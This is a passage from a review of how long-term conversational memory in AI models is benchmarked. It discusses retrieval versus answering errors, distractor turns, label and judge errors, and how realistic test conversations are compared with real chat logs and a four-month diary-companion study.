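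This treatment repairs storage, search and ranking at once and also removes the distractors. To isolate the answering stage, *MemTrace* kept the memory systems unchanged and replaced GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash as the answering model. On questions that contain a false statement about the user, Mem0's score rose from 14.6% to 59.8%. Mem0 must often have been returning usable facts that GPT-4o-mini didn't use to correct the user. With the same replacement, HippoRAG-v2's score fell from 80.2% to 69.9%, so a model that suits one system's output may not suit another's.

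The main source of loss also depends on the benchmark. In *ETAMem* (2026), 60.4% of the errors on LoCoMo involved missing or incomplete evidence, whereas in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026), 63.5% of the LoCoMo errors occurred even though the system had recovered supporting evidence. On LongMemEval, *ETAMem*'s published percentages imply 85 wrong answers out of 500, and 74 of those (87%) came after successful retrieval. The other system's figure is also 87%. Search on LongMemEval is now good enough that most remaining errors occur later, much like the poor answers at high recall in *UTILMEM*.

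### Random turns that raised the score

In *Chain on Demand*, adding random turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score on 100 LoCoMo questions, although it should have lowered the score if irrelevant turns distract a model. Lu and colleagues began with the 60 turns most similar to each question and expanded this selection in several ways, using the same model and questions each time.

| Turns passed to the model | Correct |
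|---|---|
| 60 most similar | 51.0% |
| 200 most similar | 57.0% |
| 300 most similar | 63.0% |
| 60 most similar, plus random turns to about 203 | 67.0% |
| 60 most similar, plus random turns to a matched number of tokens | 68.4% |
| 60 most similar, plus the turns just before and after each | 73.0% |

The random turns came from the same conversation, so some of them may have been evidence. LoCoMo conversations average 588 turns, and adding about 143 of the remaining 528 gives each missed evidence turn roughly a 27% chance of being included. This control therefore shows the effect of adding more turns without a targeted search, but not the effect of pure distractors. Testing pure distractors would require taking the added turns from another conversation, or at least excluding every turn that supports the answer.

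Accidental evidence probably can't explain the whole result. The 200 most similar turns contained 125 of the 142 labelled items, very likely more than the random mixture did, yet they produced a score ten points lower. Turns resembling the question may distract the model from the evidence more than random turns do. The order of the turns may also have differed, since Lu and colleagues restored the original order when they added neighbouring turns but don't say whether they did for the other selections.

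Neighbouring turns scored 4.6 points higher than random ones with about the same number of tokens. They may help because, as in *MemOps*, a single turn can be hard to understand on its own. They can also restore evidence that an earlier stage dropped. With Lu and colleagues' full method, the selected turns and their neighbours contained all the labelled evidence for 84% of the questions. But with 100 questions, a 4.6-point gain is fewer than five questions, and only 14 questions belong to the category that combines facts from several places.

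### Errors in the labels

All these traces depend on the labels including every turn that supports the answer. Suppose the user says that Ana cannot eat nuts and later mentions that she was ill after eating almond cake. If the tester labelled only the first message, a system that returns only the second has zero recall for that fact, even though the model can still plan a safe menu.

The LoCoMo results in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* suggest that questions can fairly often be answered without every labelled turn. Of the 33 questions that required combining facts, the system that searched in several ways had all the labelled evidence for four. The judge accepted 16 of its answers, so the system lacked some of the labelled evidence for at least 12 of them. Lucky guesses or a lenient judge could explain some of these. But two models, one of them the answer judge, also checked whether the retrieved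 text supported the reference answer, and a third settled disagreements. They found the text sufficient for ten questions, so at least six seem to have been answerable without every labelled turn.

People can overlook evidence too. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) describes a question whose reference answer, $720, at first seemed impossible to derive because the evidence appeared to omit a $500 workshop fee. A later check of the same evidence found that the user had stated the fee.

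The reference answers contain errors too. Three experts working on *LazyMem* (2026) found wrong reference answers for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions, or 6%. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) gives an example in which the reference answer dates an event to a Sunday, but the conversation supports Saturday. The automatic judge accepted Saturday and two human raters marked it wrong, so human ratings are not always a safe standard for checking an automatic judge.

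### Errors in the scoring

Automatic judges usually agree with people on clear cases. In *LazyMem*, the judge agreed with the majority of the experts on 97.4% of LongMemEval answers and 92.2% of LoCoMo answers. Agreement is lower when the judge can also choose "partially correct". In a check of 100 answers for *A-TMA* (2026), the judge and a person chose the same label from three options 80% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when partially correct answers counted as acceptable.

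Partial credit matters for scattered facts because judges disagree on answers that use, for example, two of the three dinner facts. In *MemTrace*, two judge models disagreed about whether 22 of 200 answers were correct. Six of those disagreements were among the 24 answers about how a fact had changed over time, a type of question on which every system scored badly.

Judges also tend to be lenient. *MemLens* (2026) compared a judge's decisions with fixed rules on questions that have a definite answer. The judge accepted wrong answers on 5.4% of items and rejected right ones on 1.0%. At those rates, if a judge marks 100 of 1,000 answers as wrong, about ten of those are actually correct, and it has accepted about 54 other answers that are wrong. A tester who traces only the marked errors would miss more than a third of the real ones.

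Strict scoring creates the opposite problem. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) scores answers by the words they share with the reference answer. If the model has the needed fact but words its answer differently, the failure counts against the answering stage. For example, answering "twice" when the reference is "two times" would look like a failure to use the evidence, even though the answer is correct.

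## How closely test chitchat resembles real conversation

A test with correct labels and fair scoring may still not predict how a model behaves with real users. In a test, the plans for Ana's dinner can be interrupted by chitchat about football that has nothing to do with them. A real user might mention the match because Ana's brother is playing in it, then move the dinner to fit the kick-off time.

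### Unrelated filler and overlapping projects

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* that irrelevant filler tests whether a model tolerates noise, but not whether it recognises what is relevant when topics intertwine. Their benchmark, EverMemBench, simulates a year of group chats at a company with 170 employees. It has five projects, each with three groups, about 10,000 messages and 845,000 tokens. The simulated employees work on connected tasks and revise earlier decisions, so most of the text around a fact concerns the same work.

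One type of question requires the model to identify the person responsible for Task A, then follow that person through several groups to find what they did next. The table compares these questions with ones that require looking up a single fact.

| Model | One fact, full history | One fact, evidence only | Several facts, full history | Several facts, evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 98.1% | 26.5% | 88.4% |
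| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 98.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

The abstract gives 26% as the accuracy "even with oracle evidence" (with the evidence supplied), but the detailed results show that 26% is the accuracy with the full history.

Gemini probably scored 26.5% because it had trouble identifying which facts to look for, as the question doesn't name the person to follow. Random failures to find single facts can't explain a score that low. If Gemini independently found each fact 97.7% of the time, a question would have to require more than 50 facts to bring the score down that far.

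Memory systems raised the weaker model's score on these questions but lowered the stronger model's. With MemOS, GPT-4.1-mini went from 2.4% to 18.9% and Gemini 3 Flash from 26.5% to 10.8%.

EverMemBench has no version with unrelated chat in place of the related messages, so its results don't show that intertwined topics are harder than unrelated filler. Gemini's single-fact score suggests that related talk need not harm simple recall. Average accuracy also fell from 54.5% on questions involving one group to 19.7% on those involving three. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tracking who said what across groups, but questions that involve more groups may also need more facts.

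### What a tester gains from artificial filler

The main argument for artificial filler is that it lets a tester add six or sixty turns about football, choose where they go, and be fairly sure that none contains the answer. Someone would have to read all of a real conversation to check whether a remark about almond cake also reveals Ana's allergy. *MT-Eval* compromised by inserting turns from real chat logs, which have natural wording but don't form a natural sequence.

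Hu and colleagues also controlled their dialogues, having Gemini 2.5 Pro write them all from a plan that fixes who does what and when, an approach that "trades raw spontaneity for reproducible realism". They kept a question only if it could be answered from the labelled evidence but not from the rest of the conversation. This filter makes errors easier to trace but favours facts that nobody repeats elsewhere. EverMemBench may therefore capture how office work fits together better than how people talk about it.

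Artificial filler is probably better for finding out why a score falls, but the size of the fall it produces is harder to generalize to ordinary use.

### Conversations written by people

LoCoMo's conversations are also largely machine-written. Its makers generated them from personas and graphs of life events, and people then edited them for consistency, according to *ENGRAM* (2025). *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) compared LoCoMo's conversations with ten message conversations between real people. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko used the same collection of real conversations to trace lost evidence.

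The human chats contained typos, slang and abbreviations. People sent an average of 2.3 messages in a row before the other person replied, and one person sent 68. The median gap between replies was about two minutes, but the longest was almost 28 hours. The machine-written speakers showed a narrower range of emotions and far more empathy than the people did.

These differences could make facts harder to find in human chats, for example when someone splits a fact into three fragments. Lee, Maharana and colleagues did not measure this directly. Many of the evidence turns that Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko traced shared no content word with the question, but only the same measurement on LoCoMo would show whether that is unusual.

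The evidence on repetition is also unclear. The paper says that participants "revisit topics 6–8 times", but its table lists those numbers under "Topics", so they may be the number of topics in each conversation.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered questions about the human chats. On questions that require combining information from several sessions, GPT-4o scored 51.9% and GPT-4o-mini 52.8%, a difference of about three answers out of 302. On questions about time, GPT-4o scored 73.7% and GPT-4o-mini 54.9%. Two models are too few to tell whether systems would rank in the same order on human and machine-written conversations.

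REALTALK isn't entirely spontaneous either. Its participants were paid, had to send at least 50 messages a day, and were told to mention times and places. They could also make things up. They were talking to each other, and people may talk quite differently to an assistant.

### Facts that change over weeks and months

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, calculate that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from no more than two sessions of a long history. Their own benchmark, Memora, simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter, and the users often change or withdraw what they said.

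| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Memora, week | Memora, month | Memora, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sessions needed for a question | 1.3 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 28.4 |
| Most sessions needed | 15 | 6 | 26 | 99 | 309 |
| Average changes or deletions before a question | 0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 14.8 |

In one example, a user sets a weekly grocery budget of $100, then reports spending $45.50 and $30.25 in separate sessions. When the user asks about the budget, the model should work out that $24.25 remains.

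Memora's score also penalises the use of outdated facts. If $P$ is the share of the $n_v$ valid facts that the answer includes, and $A$ is the share of the $n_o$ outdated facts that it leaves out, the score is

$$\max\left(0,\; P-\frac{n_o}{n_v+n_o}(1-A)\right).$$

Suppose the user cuts the budget for Ana's dinner from 60 dollars to 40, and the model suggests a nut-free menu for Friday that costs 60. The model has used two of the three valid facts and the one outdated fact, so it scores $2/3 - 1/4 \approx 0.42$. It would score 0.67 if only valid facts counted.

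Uddin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they frequently reused outdated information. Six memory systems improved results only marginally, but all six used the older GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, which may have hidden some of their benefit. The quarterly histories average about 31,000 turns, so the models without a memory system may have received only part of them.

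Memora's users also talk to an assistant far more often than most people do, averaging 155 sessions a week, or about 22 a day.

### How often real users change the subject

Chat logs give a rough idea of how often users change topic. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted user messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Opening requests made up 27.1% of the messages and new requests 40.4%, so about 55% of messages after the first were new requests. The rate of topic changes is lower, because a second translation request on the same theme counts as new, and so does the first proper question after "hi".

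Huang and colleagues found that a model could answer 36.4% of later messages in a conversation without any of the history, and that 40% referred at most to the exchange just before. Taken literally, the 40% includes the 36.4%, which would leave 60% of later messages referring to something further back.

Huang and colleagues also read 50 conversations and found three common patterns: questions about a text supplied at the start, a series of loosely related requests, and repeated revision of one piece of work. The second is the closest to a distractor-turn test, but its requests mostly stand alone and don't combine earlier facts.

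Real requests often spread over several messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) reports that in conversations with at least five user messages, the last one typically contained only about 18% of the distinct content words. A model that read only the last message would miss most of those words, but the percentage doesn't show how many needed facts it would miss. A change of subject would also lower the percentage.

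Long stretches of chitchat seem to be rare. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, while the dinner example has six exchanges about football. This average may miss small talk inside longer conversations on other topics.

The logs represent ordinary use imperfectly. More than 60% of WildChat conversations and 67% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, have only two turns, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026). Those two turns are probably one question and one reply, so there is no earlier fact to retrieve. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M, a version that Huang and colleagues used, began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. Many of these probably came from software rather than people typing. The paper that introduced *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) warns that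 the collection's topics, many of them about programming, may not reflect real-world use.

### Long service calls and a four-month diary

Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents, tested whether rambling customers make a model fail (Ostwald, Kamp and Vasan, 2025, *The never-ending conversation*). Its simulated customers added filler, gave one detail at a time or asked for clarification before answering, which made conversations two to three times longer. GPT-4.1's success rate on airline tasks did not change significantly. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini struggled when customers asked two clarifying questions before each answer, because it often mistook the questions for new instructions.

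Parloa has an interest in showing that its agents can handle long calls. The evidence is also fairly weak, because Ostwald and colleagues rely on overlapping confidence intervals, which can occur even when a difference is significant. They found that in conversations with a lot of added clutter, 60–70% of the tokens were data from other software, such as order records, and only 20–30% came from the customer. Chitchat may therefore be a small part of what a customer-service model has to search.

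For *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) paid 40 people to talk for four months to Luke, an AI diary companion running on GPT-4.1-mini. Users averaged 47 sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each session one of seven memory settings, ranging from a short summary of earlier conversations to that summary plus the whole history.

Average accuracy on three benchmarks, including LoCoMo and REALTALK, rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the whole history. User satisfaction hardly changed, and each setting's average rating was within 0.06 standard deviations of the rating for the summary alone. This suggests that a large gain on a recall benchmark may make little difference to users. It doesn't show that users are indifferent to memory, because every setting included the summary.

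Sumida and colleagues then examined 72 moments when users referred to earlier conversations. In one, a user planned to relax with music that Luke had recommended. Given the whole history, the model replied kindly but didn't mention any of the musicians, although it named them when asked directly. The table compares answers to such direct questions with replies in the conversation.

| How GPT-4.1-mini gets the history | Direct questions answered correctly | Replies that show memory of the topic |
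|---|---|---|
| Reads all of it | 78.8% | 22.2% |
| Letta | 61.4% | 56.9% |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 58.3% |

The ranking in conversation is the reverse of the ranking on direct questions. The setting that answered the most questions when asked directly was the least likely to use its information in conversation. Letta generates replies through its own process, so the comparison with it is only approximate.

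The percentages in the last column depend heavily on the judge. Across the seven original settings, a strict judge accepted 25.4% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies and a lenient one accepted 76.1%. Luke also had instructions to aim for replies of one or two sentences, which leaves little room for details. Users tended to be more satisfied when a reply showed memory, but that finding comes from only 48 sessions.

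None of these benchmarks measures the effect of adding chitchat, so the diary study is indirect evidence about distractor-turn tests. But distractor-turn tests also usually end with a direct question, so they would miss the same failure.

### What makes a test too easy or too hard

Direct questions can make a test too easy. *RealCompanion* (2026) points out that a benchmark made of questions never tests whether the model can judge when to retrieve something. *Locomo-Plus* continues the dialogue naturally without announcing a memory task, and systems score lower on it than on LoCoMo. Some of the drop may be because it also tests less explicit information.

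Facts can also be too easy to spot. Ostwald and colleagues argue that an inserted fact often looks nothing like the text around it. Hong and colleagues' mixed results only partly support this. Stronger evidence shows that obviously irrelevant filler makes a test easier. On the questions in *Lost in the Noise* that combine documents, similar passages lowered several models' scores far more than random chats did.

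Models may also have an advantage in tests because the users tend to say everything the model needs. *LifeBench* (2026) criticises LoCoMo and LongMemEval for often assuming that people state information explicitly and fully in chat. A real user may never mention Ana's allergy because it is already in an email.

Abrupt changes of subject could make a test too hard, but a single change is not unrealistic. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) reports that users routinely change topics suddenly, although it gives no rate. The dinner layout with chitchat between the facts has four changes in 19 turns, which may well be less common than a single change.

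Tests that mention each fact only once may also be too hard. In the diary study, users referred back to earlier conversations 73 times. In 62 of those cases they repeated the information, with phrases such as "As I mentioned before", and in the other 11 they checked whether Luke remembered. Some may have repeated themselves because Luke had already forgotten, but the repetition still gave the model another chance to find the fact.
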